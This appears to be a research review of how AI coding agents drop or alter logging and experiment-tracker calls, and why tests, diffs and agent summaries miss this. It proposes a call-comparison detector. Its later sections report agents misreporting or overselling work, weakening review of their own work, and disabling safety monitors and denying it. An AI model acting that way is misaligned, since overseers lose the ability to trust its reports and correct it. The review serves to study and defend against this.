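Between 95.6% and 100% of the outputs were valid, but only 11.1% to 19.6% were aligned with the developers' change. Agents removed logging that the developers had kept in 49.9% to 64.9% of tasks. Codex was the most cautious. It removed 291 pieces of logging code that the developers had kept, compared with 726 for Claude Code, but it missed 514 of the intended removals, compared with 357 for Claude Code.

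Alignment is low partly because agents also edited other code. OpenHands with Gemini 3.7 Flash removed exactly the right logging in 35.9% of tasks, but in almost half of those it also made other edits that the developers had not made. Claude Code did the same in more than half of the tasks where it chose the right logging.

The results also depend on the kind of removal. These figures are averages over the eight combinations, again in percent:

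| Task | Aligned | Exactly the right logging removed | Precision | Recall | Unrelated code preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting logging statements | 19.4 | 28.7 | 51.2 | 65.8 | 52.0 |
| Deleting imports and setup | 11.7 | 62.8 | 92.1 | 79.9 | 25.5 |
| Replacing logging | 5.9 | 14.8 | 34.9 | 39.1 | 43.6 |

Agents were good at recognising imports and setup code that could be removed, though they usually changed something else in the file too. They did worst when the logging needed a replacement. The scoring may exaggerate this weakness because it appears to count any new code outside the logging as an unrelated edit, which could include the replacement itself. But agents removed exactly the right logging in only 14.8% of these tasks, and other edits do not affect that figure. Migrating code to a new framework is a similar task, but LogRem contains no migrations of training code,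 so these results only suggest how agents might handle one.

### Knowing why the logging should go

In one Java file, the developers deleted a warning that appeared when the program could not find Conscrypt, a security library. They explained in their discussion that Conscrypt is normally absent on desktop Java, so the warning reported a harmless condition. Claude Code kept this warning and instead deleted log messages from the checks of the Android version. OpenHands with Gemini 3.7 Flash made the same choice as the developers. Neither agent had seen the discussion, and it would be hard to tell from the code alone which messages people found useful.

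The researchers then repeated the tasks for the combinations with the lowest and highest alignment, this time providing the original commit message (the developers' own note on the change) and any discussion they could find. Alignment doubled from 11.1% to 22.2% for Claude Code and rose from 19.6% to 28.2% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.7 Flash. General guidance on why and how developers remove logging added less than two percentage points in each case. Some of the disagreement therefore came from missing information about the project. But a commit message often describes the change itself, so the agent may have learned from it what to delete as well as why.

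Even with this extra context, the agents' output did not match the developers' change in more than 70% of tasks. Some of these outputs may still be acceptable, since the study treats the developers' version as one acceptable answer among several. For example, an agent that deletes a different redundant message may have improved the program.

### Why over-removal is not a rate of silent changes

Every agent in the study was asked to remove logging, so the over-removal rate of 49.9% to 64.9% is weak evidence of how often agents remove logging when asked to do something else. The rate could be much lower in an ordinary rewrite, since the agent has no reason to look for logging to delete. But an agent working on speed or structure might also give logging less attention and drop calls that it would have considered carefully in a removal task.

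LogRem also leaves out the projects' tests and the agents' summaries, so it cannot show whether a removal was silent. Its figures are better evidence that agents able to edit logging code without breaking the syntax often make different choices from developers about which records to keep.

### Logging in agents' pull requests

Ouatiti and colleagues studied coding agents doing ordinary work by comparing 4,550 pull requests written by agents with 3,276 written by people in the same 81 open-source repositories. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that a project's developers can review before accepting. The repositories used Python, Java, JavaScript or TypeScript, and each had at least ten pull requests from agents and ten from people.

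Agents changed logging in 20.7% of their pull requests, and people did so in 23.4% of theirs. People also changed logging more often when the two were compared within each repository. Four repositories had no logging changes, and of the other 77, people changed logging more often in 45 and agents in 29. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.019), and in a typical repository agents changed logging about 16% less often than people.

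A lower rate could mean that agents delete less logging, add less, or leave poor messages uncorrected. The study counts additions, modifications and removals together, so its figures do not distinguish between these possibilities. A pull request that deletes a needed error message counts toward the 20.7% in the same way as one that adds a useful message.

The study also measured log density, the number of changed logging statements per 1,000 changed lines. Across all repositories, agents and people did not differ significantly (p = 0.274). In the 67 repositories where both groups had changed logging, agents changed about 30% more statements per 1,000 lines. But they also made smaller pull requests, which tend to have a higher log density whether an agent or a person writes them. In pull requests of more than 2,500 lines, the two groups' densities were almost identical, at 1.64 and 1.59 statements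 per 1,000 lines.

Where people and agents put their logging is more relevant to training code, which records most of its metrics inside a loop. In 32.5% of the repositories, people put more of their logging inside loops than agents did. We can't tell from the data whether agents would also be less careful with existing logging. The agents are also fairly old. The paper gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, as examples of the models behind them.

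### Instructions about logging

Developers rarely tell agents how to handle logging. Ouatiti and colleagues could read at least some of the instructions for 1,308 of the agents' pull requests, either in an issue (a description of a task or bug) or in a file of standing instructions for agents. Only 61 of these pull requests (4.7%) had an instruction about logging.

| Source | Instruction | Pull requests | Followed |
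|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Add logging | 5 | 2 |
| Issue | Modify logging | 8 | 3 |
| Issue | Remove logging | 2 | 0 |
| Standing instructions | Add logging | 36 | 3 |
| Standing instructions | Remove debugging output before finishing | 10 | 10 |

The 67% failure rate mentioned earlier matches the result for instructions in issues, where agents followed 5 of 15. That is a very small sample. Across both sources, agents followed 8 of 49 requests to add or modify logging.

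Agents did not necessarily ignore the other 41. Some agents may never have received the file of standing instructions, and a general rule such as "log all errors" may not apply to a pull request that handles no errors. The perfect score for removing debugging output is no more reliable, because all ten cases come from one project and an agent that never added debugging output would have passed. Agents followed 3 of the 11 detailed instructions in issues and 2 of the 4 vague ones, so more specific wording did not seem to help.

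None of these categories covers an instruction to keep the existing logging unchanged, which a developer would write to protect a metric.

### Who edits the logging afterwards

Among pull requests that changed logging, 77.2% of the agents' and 81.6% of the humans' received further logging edits in later commits before developers merged them. In the revised agent pull requests, people made all the later logging edits in 54.5%, bots made all of them in 35.1%, and both made edits in the rest. Counted by logging statement, people made 72.5% of the later edits to agents' work.

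Ouatiti and colleagues call these edits repairs and the people who make them "silent janitors". "Repair" may be too strong a word, because the count includes every later addition, modification or deletion, whatever the reason, and human pull requests were revised slightly more often. Still, the figures show that people do most of the work on logging in code that agents wrote. They mostly do it without comment, since only about 2% of pull requests in either group received review feedback about logging.

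### Unrequested edits to other code

Studies of code editing in general come closer to the problem of changes that nobody requested. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python programs and asked models to repair them. Because the researchers knew the smallest possible repair, they could measure how much each model had changed beyond it:

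excess = d(model's version, buggy version) − d(smallest repair, buggy version)

Here d is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The average excess was 0.195, so the unnecessary editing amounted to roughly a fifth of the program. In one case, changing a single line would have fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and its version passed the same tests.

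Zhu and colleagues looked more closely at 530 repairs that passed the tests but had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 labeled 34.7% of them as changing the program's outputs, its side effects or the way it modified its data. A repair that removed a logging call would belong in this group, but the researchers did not count logging separately. The 34.7% also applies only to the most heavily edited repairs, and the programs were short, averaging about ten lines.

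Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and slightly increased the number of successful repairs. In *CROCODIL* (2026), which used changes from real pull requests to Rust libraries, asking for the smallest possible edit did not consistently make the edits smaller. Models also edited more when another model had written the code. The two results may differ because real changes often lack the obvious small repair that a planted bug has. An instruction to preserve existing code takes little effort to add and is probably worth giving, but neither study tested whether it keeps models from removing or changing a metric.

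### The missing measurement for experiment trackers

Both studies of agents and logging identify logging statements by name. LogRem's Python matcher looks for standard names such as `logging`, `logger` and `_log`, and Ouatiti and colleagues search for similar names followed by a severity level. Foalem and colleagues give `logger.info`, `dllogger.log`, `wandb.log` and `mlflow.log_metrics` as examples of how machine-learning projects record a model's performance. Going by their published descriptions, both matchers would match only `logger.info` of these. If an agent in the LogRem study deleted a `wandb.log` call, the scoring would count this as an edit to unrelated code.

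Searches of the research literature found no study that measures how often coding agents remove or alter tracker calls. Three papers cover related questions.

In *Automating Code Adaptation for MLOps*, Patel, Ramanan and colleagues (2024) asked models to add tracking to training programs. With three attempts per program, GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded on every program in the Weights & Biases test. This suggests that even an old model could write tracker calls, but the programs had no tracker calls to begin with, so the test could not show whether models remove existing ones. The scoring would also have missed some lost code, because an answer could succeed even if the model left out parts of the program that the task did not affect.

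For *Automated File-Level Logging Generation for Machine Learning Applications using LLMs* (2025), Ruiz Rodriguez, Khatoonabadi and Shihab deleted all the logging statements from 4,073 Python files in machine-learning projects and asked GPT-4o mini to write new ones. The model put logging in 63.91% of the places where developers had it, but recorded only 40.58% of the variables they had. It also wrote about five times as many statements as the developers. If newer models behave similarly, an agent asked to restore lost logging would add many statements but still omit much of the information that the original ones recorded. The study excluded experiment trackers because few of its files used them (118 used MLflow and 32 used Weights & Biases).

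*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (Wong, 2026) reports 1,445 trials in which a program proposed changes to machine-learning experiments, usually with a language model choosing the change. The system labels trials in which the expected metric is missing, and none of the 1,445 received that label. This is weak evidence that agents preserve metrics, because the proposals mostly changed individual settings, such as the learning rate, rather than rewriting the program. The system also checked only the metric it needed for its decisions, so other metrics could have disappeared without triggering the label.

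### An experiment that would supply it

A direct test could use part of Wong's design, in which the agent controls neither the code that reads the metric nor the record of each trial. Researchers would collect, for example, 40 open-source training programs that use a tracker and can complete a short run in a few minutes. They would replace the tracker's package with a stand-in of the same name that records every call, including its metric name, step and value, in a file the agent cannot edit. They would leave the training code as its developers wrote it.

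The researchers would request ten changes to each program without mentioning logging, such as speeding up the data loading, splitting a long file into modules or moving to a ready-made trainer. For each of the 400 rewrites, they would run the old and new versions with the same data and random seed. They would also run both on data that makes the loss break down, to test the alerts. They would then classify every original recording call as kept, lost or altered. If an agent deleted the call that records the gradient norm from the example loop and doubled the interval between evaluations, they would count one call as lost, one as altered and four as kept.

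Deciding whether a change was silent takes two more checks. The project's own tests have to pass, and readers who do not know the results have to judge whether the agent's summary mentions the change. The main result would be

silent-change rate = rewrites with at least one silent change / all rewrites that still train the model

Repeating the experiment with the added instruction "keep all metrics and logging unchanged" would show whether the instruction helps. LogRem also lacks a human baseline, which would require classifying developers' refactorings in the same way, including those that left the logging alone.

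If 20 of 400 rewrites contained a silent change, the rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 7%. If none did, the true rate would probably be below 1%. Both estimates assume that the rewrites are independent, but ten rewrites of the same program are likely to put the same calls at risk. The real uncertainty would therefore be larger, and adding programs would reduce it more than adding requests per program.

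The agents in the LogRem study averaged between 48 and 357 seconds per task, so 400 rewrites would take about 5 to 40 hours of agent time. Rewriting a training program would probably take longer than deleting log messages from one file, and the training runs would add to the cost, but a small research group could afford the experiment.

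## Why tests, code review and the agent's summary miss the change

Most rewrites go through tests and code review before they reach a project's main code, and the agent usually summarizes what it did. Each of these checks can miss different things. Tests check only the outputs that developers chose to compare, for the inputs they selected.

### Equivalence relative to the observed outputs

Let O be the set of outputs that a test compares and I the set of inputs that it tries. An old program P and a rewritten program P′ are equivalent relative to O and I if

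o(P, i) = o(P′, i) for every output o in O and every input i in I

Here o(P, i) is the value of output o when P runs on input i. Adding outputs to O or inputs to I makes the condition harder to meet. If O leaves out the records a run produces, P and P′ can be equivalent even though P′ records nothing, and adding inputs will not reveal the difference.

The constructed test below checks one output of the example training loop, the loss of the trained model on a fixed batch:

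```python
def test_training():
    model = train(config, seed=0, micro_batches=20)
    model.eval()
    final_loss = loss_fn(model(x_fixed), y_fixed).item()
    assert abs(final_loss - 5.13) < 0.01     # 5.13 came from the old program
```

The test still passes if an agent deletes the gradient-norm call, or even all six recording calls.

The test also tries too few inputs. It stops after 20 micro-batches to save time, by which point the old program has made five records (the configuration, two losses and two gradient norms). The evaluation hook first runs at micro-batch 250 and the program saves its first checkpoint at 500, so the test would still pass if an agent introduced a bug that crashes the program at either point. Ordinary test data will not trigger the alert either.

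Whether a test catches the change can depend on which value it reads. If `train` returned the last value of `loss` and the test checked that instead, the tidy-up that divides `loss` by 4 before recording it would make the test fail, because the returned value would be a quarter of the expected one. The test above passes after the same edit. A project can bring the records into O by writing tests that read them, but a test suite may instead switch the experiment tracker off.

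### How often rewrites change the outputs that tests do check

Language models often change a program's ordinary outputs too, and tests miss some of those changes. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used differential fuzzing to measure how often each happens. A tool generates many inputs and runs the old and new code on each. A refactoring counts as non-equivalent if the outputs differ on even one input.

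Dristi and Dwyer gave six models solutions to 364 Python problems from three common benchmarks. They asked each model to make every solution faster and, in a separate request, simpler. They told the models to return the code unchanged if they could not improve it safely. Of the 4,368 answers, 3,538 ran without a timeout or a compilation error. The researchers tested each of these on 2,000 generated inputs if it was a single function, or 1,000 if it was a whole program.

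| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Refactorings | Not equivalent | Not equivalent, but passed the existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 (20.7% of the 333) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 (21.6% of the 194) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 (22.4% of the 406) |
| All three | | 3,538 | 933 (26.4%) | 202 (21.7% of the 933) |

GPT-4o had the lowest rate of non-equivalent refactorings, at 18.6%, and Codestral had the highest, at 35.1%. Requests to simplify code led to non-equivalent refactorings about as often as requests to make it faster, although simplifying usually takes smaller edits.

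The existing tests caught almost four in five of the faulty refactorings. Assuming every equivalent refactoring also passed, 2,807 refactorings passed, and about 7% of those had changed the program's output. More tests did not clearly help, since APPS had the most tests per problem and its tests still missed the largest share of faulty refactorings. This may be because many of those tests follow the same path through the code, but the APPS programs are also the most complex.

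The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But the benchmark problems are much shorter and simpler than most real software, so the error rate on real software could be higher. Like the tests it improves on, the method can miss changes to recording calls, because fuzzing adds thousands of inputs to I but leaves O unchanged. If a refactoring deleted a call that writes to a log file, Dristi and Dwyer's checker would rate the two versions as equivalent unless the log was part of the output it compared.

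*RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) studied larger programs, sampling 1,000 pairs of a method and its test from each of ten open-source Java projects with at least 1,000 working tests each. Four models refactored the code, and a refactoring counted as correct if it compiled and passed the associated tests. The median pass rate across projects was 66.1% for StarCoder2, 73.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder, 77.2% for Claude Sonnet and 80.8% for GPT-4o. Adding worked examples to the prompt made almost no difference.

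GPT-4o's 19.2% failure rate and its 18.6% in the fuzzing study measure different things, because Cordeiro and colleagues count code that does not compile as a failure, while Dristi and Dwyer exclude it. The Java study also counts only failures that the tests caught, so the share of refactorings that changed behaviour was probably higher than its failure rates.

Cordeiro and colleagues sorted 300 of the failures by hand. The largest groups were misunderstood context or invented code (24.3%), inconsistent renaming (15.3%), unrequested additions (13.7%) and incomplete code (11.3%). Mistakes like these can affect recording calls without failing a test. For example, if a model renames the metric `val/loss` in one place but not in another, the program runs normally and the tests pass, whereas the same mistake with the function `track` stops the program with an error.

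### Repair that stops when the tests pass

The Java study also tested a repair agent. The agent first restores any imports that the refactoring dropped, balances the brackets and fixes simple type errors, all without using a language model. This raised the share of StarCoder2's refactorings that passed the tests from 68.4% to 80.3%. If a refactoring still fails, a language model uses the test errors and a comparison of the two versions to explain what went wrong, and StarCoder2 writes a new version. The agent repeats this up to ten times, stopping once the tests pass. This raised the pass rate to 93.4%, with most of the gain in the first three attempts.

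If a refactoring drops a recording call that no test depends on, the code passes its tests on the first run, so the repair never starts. The agent might restore a tracker's import, but the calls that used it would still be missing.

The stopping rule could also lead an agent to delete a recording call. Suppose a refactoring renames `grad_norm` to `gradient_norm` but leaves the old name in the line that records it. The test crashes on that line. Correcting the name and deleting the line both make the test pass, so either one satisfies the rule. RefactorAssist tells the model to keep its edits small, but both repairs change only one line. This is an inference from the design, and the study did not count such deletions.

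Another refactoring agent, described in *RefAgent* (2025), uses a tool called EvoSuite to generate regression tests from the original program before it starts refactoring. It runs these together with the developers' own tests, and drops the refactoring if a class still fails after several attempts at a fix. The generated tests can catch changes in behaviour that the developers never thought to test, but they would catch a lost log call only if one of them checked the log.

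### What a reviewer sees in a diff

A reviewer usually works from a diff, a list of the lines that a change removes (marked with a minus sign) and adds (marked with a plus sign). Moved code appears as a deletion in one place and an addition in another. In this constructed example, an agent has moved the training loop into a function in a new file:

```diff
--- train.py
-    if i % 10 == 0:
-        track("train/loss", loss.item(), step=i)
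-        track("train/grad_norm", grad_norm(model), step=i)
-    if i % 4 == 0:
-        optimizer.step()

+++ loop.py
+        if i % 10 == 0:
+            track("train/loss", loss.item(), step=i)
+        if i % 4 == 0:
+            optimizer.step()
```

The missing line is easy to find here because the two blocks are short and next to each other. In a real diff, they could be hundreds of lines apart, with other edits between them. Every moved line also has new indentation, so a tool that looks for exact matches may not pair it with its old version. Counting lines doesn't reveal the missing line either, because the diff removes 16 lines from one file and adds 16 to the other. The new function has 15 of the loop's 16 lines, plus a line with the function's name.

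Some edits change what a program records without changing the call that records it. When an agent divides `loss` by 4 a few lines above the recording call, the diff marks the division and shows the call as unchanged context. Diffs typically include about three lines of context on each side of an edit, so if the call is 40 lines further down, the reviewer will not see it. If a library upgrade changes a default setting, the diff may show only the new version number.

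*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) suggests that agents' pull requests may deserve closer review if they delete a lot of code or touch many files, although it notes that further work is needed to link these signs to actual problems. These signs would help with a large migration, but they would miss a pull request that speeds up data loading and drops one metric, because it deletes little code and touches few files.

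### More code for each reviewer

Reviewers also have more code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

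| Measure | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer, relative to early 2025 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
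| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests, and the median pull request was 1.7 times as large, so each reviewer had very roughly 3.5 times as many changed lines to read. The company handled most of the increase with AI reviewers. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled.

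The available measures do not show more faulty code getting through. Reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier one, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. People also still reviewed AI-written code. Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

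These results count against the idea that overloaded reviewers let quality collapse. He and colleagues also read them as evidence against a sudden drop, but warn that many defects never lead to a revert or quick fix. The changes labelled as AI might also be safer than the rest, and the data come from a single company with unusually generous access to AI tools.

The revert rate is a particularly poor guide to lost records, because somebody has to notice a fault before they can revert it. Users will probably complain about a broken login page within hours, but a missing gradient norm may go unnoticed until a training run fails months later and someone looks for the curve. The study did not examine logging, and its revert rate could have been the same whether reviewers at this company caught every deleted metric or missed them all. Ouatiti and colleagues found that reviewers rarely comment on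 logging.

### What the agent's summary leaves out

A reviewer with a long diff and little time is likely to use the agent's description to decide which parts to read closely. If the description mentions only data loading, the reviewer may skim the lines that record metrics.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) studies pull request descriptions that do not match the code, and argues that agents could produce misleading ones at scale because they write them without human oversight. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* provides evidence that most descriptions are reasonably good. It measured the similarity between description and diff with CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, and the average was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. With a related model, GraphCodeBERT, the averages were 0.83 and 0.78.

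These scores show that the descriptions are generally on the right topic, but the scores are much less sensitive to omissions. If an agent rewrites 300 lines of data loading and deletes one recording call, a description that covers only the data loading will still be very similar to the diff.

Developers do catch agents misreporting their work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes, and 22.58% involved an inaccurate report by the agent, such as claiming that failed work had succeeded. That share grew over time, even as the overall rate of episodes fell. The percentage is a share of these episodes, not of all sessions. The study also counted only problems that a developer raised in the conversation,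 so it excludes any omission that nobody noticed.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, examined about 8,600 sessions rather than relying on complaints. Some sessions came from Transluce staff's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. One behaviour it measured was overselling, which means giving a user the impression that work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supports. An agent oversells if it reports a test as passed without running it, leaves an error out of its summary while claiming success, or invents a result, whether or not it intends to deceive.

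Claude Opus 5, acting as the judge, compared the agent's claims with the evidence in the session, such as test results and error messages, and decided whether the agent had oversold its work and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if it was flagrant, for example because the agent's own reasoning showed that it knew a claim was false, or if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. The researchers refined the judge's instructions on 100 randomly chosen sessions and by comparison with a small set that people had labelled. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued as strongly as it could against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it.

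Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions (about 86) and 0.1% of 3,627 of its own (about four). It also found severe cases of agents weakening the review of their own work without permission in 1.9% of the public sessions and 0.0% of its own. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents on ordinary coding tasks had weakened its internal monitoring and that one had denied doing so, and the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

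The gap between 1.8% and 0.1% makes it risky to apply either rate to other developers. The two groups probably gave their agents different tasks and instructions, and the models also varied. Transluce warns against comparing models for the same reason. The study does not independently confirm the findings of Tang and colleagues, because more than a quarter of their sessions also came from SWE-chat.

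The measure also works poorly for silent changes. Omissions were harder for the judge to detect than false statements, because it had to check the whole session for something the agent should have said. The judge also could not see the full codebase, so it often could not tell how much a change mattered. The earlier summary "Faster data loading, same training results" left out the deleted gradient-norm call, but the trained model was unchanged, the tests passed, and there was no error for the agent to hide. A judge might accept that summary or might decide that "training results" includes the records, but it would be unlikely to call the case severe.

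## Finding the change by comparing the code before and after

A short program can find recording calls that a coding agent deleted by listing the calls in the old and new versions of the code and comparing the lists. This works even if the tests pass and the agent's summary doesn't mention the deletion. The program needs no GPU or training run, so a project could use it on every rewrite.

### Listing and matching the calls

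A text search for `track` would also find the word in comments and messages. A parser avoids this by turning the code into a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a program nest, such as a call inside a condition inside a loop. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive*, used both methods to find logging statements in 60 open-source projects in six programming languages. A quick text search picked out files likely to contain logging, and a parser then found the statements.

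The comparison has five steps:

1. Write down the names of the functions that make records in the project. For the example training loop, these are `save_config`, `alert`, `track` and `save_checkpoint`.
2. Parse every source file of the old version and of the new version into a syntax tree.
3. List every call to one of those functions. For each call, note the function that contains it, the metric name, the other arguments, the enclosing loop and the conditions under which it runs. Replace each loop variable with a neutral placeholder, so that renaming `i` to `n` makes no difference.
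4. Match the two lists in rounds. First pair the calls that agree in every field. Among the rest, pair those that differ only in the function or file that contains them. Finally, pair calls to the same recording function that share a metric name or a recorded value.
5. Report every old call without a partner as missing and every new call without a partner as new. Report a pair as moved if the containing function or file differs, and as altered if anything else does.

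Each call in the old code can match only one call in the new code, so if a file contains two identical calls and the agent deletes one, the program reports one as missing. The scoring in *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* also pairs logging code one to one. The lists of calls have to cover the whole repository, because a program that compared one file at a time would report every call that moved to another file as missing.

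### The example loop, compared by hand

In this constructed rewrite, an agent has moved the example loop into a function:

```python
def run_training(config, model, optimizer, micro_batches, val_data):
    save_config(config)
    for n, (x, y) in enumerate(micro_batches, start=1):
        loss = loss_fn(model(x), y)
        if torch.isnan(loss):
            alert(f"loss is not a number at micro-batch {n}")
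        (loss / 4).backward()
        if n % 10 == 0:
            track("train/loss", loss.item(), step=n)
        if n % 4 == 0:
            optimizer.step()
            optimizer.zero_grad()
            track("train/lr", optimizer.param_groups[0]["lr"], step=n)
        if n % 500 == 0:
            track("eval_loss", evaluate(model, val_data), step=n)
            save_checkpoint(model, optimizer, step=n)
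```

The first round finds no pairs, because the old calls were outside any function and the new ones are inside `run_training`. The second round pairs the configuration, the alert, the training loss and the checkpoint. This leaves the gradient norm and `val/loss` on the old list, and the learning rate (`train/lr`) and `eval_loss` on the new one. The third round pairs `val/loss` with `eval_loss` because both record `evaluate(model, val_data)`. The gradient norm and the learning rate share only the function `track`, so they stay unpaired.

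| Old call | When it ran | New call | When it runs | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `save_config` | once | `save_config` | once | moved |
| `alert` | loss is not a number | `alert` | loss is not a number | moved |
| `track`, `train/loss` | every 10 micro-batches | `track`, `train/loss` | every 10 | moved |
| `track`, `train/grad_norm` | every 10 | none | | missing |
| `track`, `val/loss` | every 250 | `track`, `eval_loss` | every 500 | moved, altered |
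| `save_checkpoint` | every 500 | `save_checkpoint` | every 500 | moved |
| none | | `track`, `train/lr` | every 4 | new |

The comparison program can hide the four calls that only moved, which leaves three lines to read. Counting records would have been misleading. The rewritten program makes 355 records in a healthy run, up from 207, because it records the learning rate 250 times.

### Matching after a move or a new name

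Whoever designs the comparison has to choose how similar two calls must be to form a pair. If the third round paired any two calls to `track`, it would match the gradient norm with the learning rate and report one altered call, and a reader might not realise that a metric had been removed. If it required the same metric name, it would report `val/loss` as missing and `eval_loss` as new. The stricter rule is probably safer, since a reader who sees those two lines together can easily guess that they refer to the same metric.

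Zhong and colleagues checked that logging statements stayed the same when they rewrote the code around them. Their benchmark tests how well language models write the logging statements that developers had added to real projects. A model might do well because it had seen the public code in training, so the researchers also rewrote the surrounding functions to look different but do the same job. For example, they wrote `1024` as `0x400`, or turned an `elif` into an `if` inside an `else`. They parsed each rewritten function and accepted it only if the new syntax tree contained the original logging statement with its text, severity, message and variables unchanged. They rewrote 625 of 744 functions this way and found no suitable rewrite for the other 119.

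They also protected the code that had recently set the logged variables and the conditions that controlled whether the statement ran. A comparison of recording calls could check both. It would then catch the earlier edit that divided `loss` by 4 a line or two above an unchanged `track` call. But it would also flag deliberate changes to how the program computes the loss, and it would miss changes of meaning that show up only in a run's output.

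These rewrites were mild and never moved a statement to another function. Matching code across versions of a real project is harder, but Zhong and colleagues could discard the difficult cases. To build the benchmark, they searched 1,645,840 commits for logging that developers had added. They rejected a case if they could not identify the same function in the old version with certainty, or if anything except logging had changed in the function. This left the 744 cases. Allowing up to eight other edits in the function would have left 7,935, so developers seem to add logging mostly while changing other code. A program that checks an agent's rewrite can't discard messy cases, so it should report which matches are uncertain.

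### Changes that leave the lists identical

Some edits stop a record from reaching the tracker without changing any entry on the list of calls. Two standard techniques, call graphs and reachability analysis, can find some of these edits. A call graph maps which functions call which others. Reachability analysis uses this map and the order of the lines within each function to work out which code can run. The edits in the table are constructed examples.

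| Edit | Why the lists still match | Do these techniques help? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes `log_metrics(grad_norm=g)`, a call to a project function that passes its arguments to `track` | The `track` call inside `log_metrics` is still there | Yes, the call graph shows that `log_metrics` makes records too |
| It deletes the line that attaches a callback to the trainer | The callback and its `track` call are still there | Partly, if the analysis includes the trainer's rules for callbacks |
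| It sets the tracker to "none" in a configuration file | No code has changed | No |
| It removes "val" from a list of datasets, and the program builds metric names with `f"{split}/loss"` | One call makes all the records, and it is unchanged | No, although tracing the values of `split` can help |
| It deletes the only call to a function that saves checkpoints | The `save_checkpoint` call inside the function is still there | Yes, nothing can reach the function any more |

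The function `log_metrics` is a wrapper, which means it exists mainly to call another function. Adding every function that directly or indirectly calls `track` would make the list of names too broad, because it would include the program's main function. A workable limit is to add only functions that pass one of their own arguments to a recording call.

*Automated Proactive Logging Quality Improvement for Large-Scale Codebases*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, describes a tool that searches code at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, for places where logging should exist. Wrappers caused false alarms. The tool flagged functions for not logging errors that their calling functions logged. It also suggested adding details, such as a request's identifier, that the company's own logger already added to every message. To avoid these mistakes, the researchers had the tool check the calling functions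 and trace where each logger got its behaviour.

This tracing is difficult if a program receives its logger from outside when it starts, or looks up functions by name while it runs. Li and colleagues therefore followed every possible path and had a language model read the code along each one to decide which paths were real. The tool performed worse without this stage. In normal use, developers accepted 68.12% of its suggestions for better logging, but the tool was not reporting deleted calls.

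Callbacks are difficult for a different reason. The trainer's own code calls them, so a call graph built only from the project's files has no path to any callback, attached or not. The analysis would report them all as unreachable unless someone configured it to treat attaching a callback as calling it. Zhong and colleagues avoided a similar difficulty by excluding logging inside unnamed callbacks.

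Configuration files need a separate comparison. Comparing the old and new settings one by one will show that someone changed `report_to` to "none". But if the project's files never mention the setting, the comparison will miss a library upgrade that changes the default, as version 5 of Transformers did.

A call can also stay reachable but run less often. In the constructed example below, an agent has added the first two lines above an existing recording call:

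```python
    if i % 4 != 0:
        continue            # skip to the next micro-batch
    if i % 10 == 0:
        track("train/loss", loss.item(), step=i)
```

The program now records the loss only when `i` is a multiple of both 4 and 10, which means a multiple of 20, so it makes 50 records instead of 100. The logging call and the condition directly around it are unchanged, and a basic reachability analysis will find that the call can still run. To catch the edit, the comparison has to treat every early exit from the loop as a condition on the lines below it.

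### A fixed rule or a language model

A team could instead use a language model to read the diff and look for records that the new code no longer produces. A model can recognise an unfamiliar wrapper from its code, or explain that a ready-made trainer now records the training loss. But language models have been much worse at detecting what is missing from a text than what someone has added.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this on diffs from pull requests. They deleted about 10% of the changed lines in each diff, showed 14 models the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100% for a perfect answer. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, scored 40.0%. When they inserted unrelated lines instead of deleting any, the three models they tested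 each scored at least 86.2%.

A few lines of ordinary code can solve the deletion task perfectly, because the task only requires comparing two lists. All 14 models were released by mid-2025, and newer ones are probably better at it. An agent that can run code could write that code itself.

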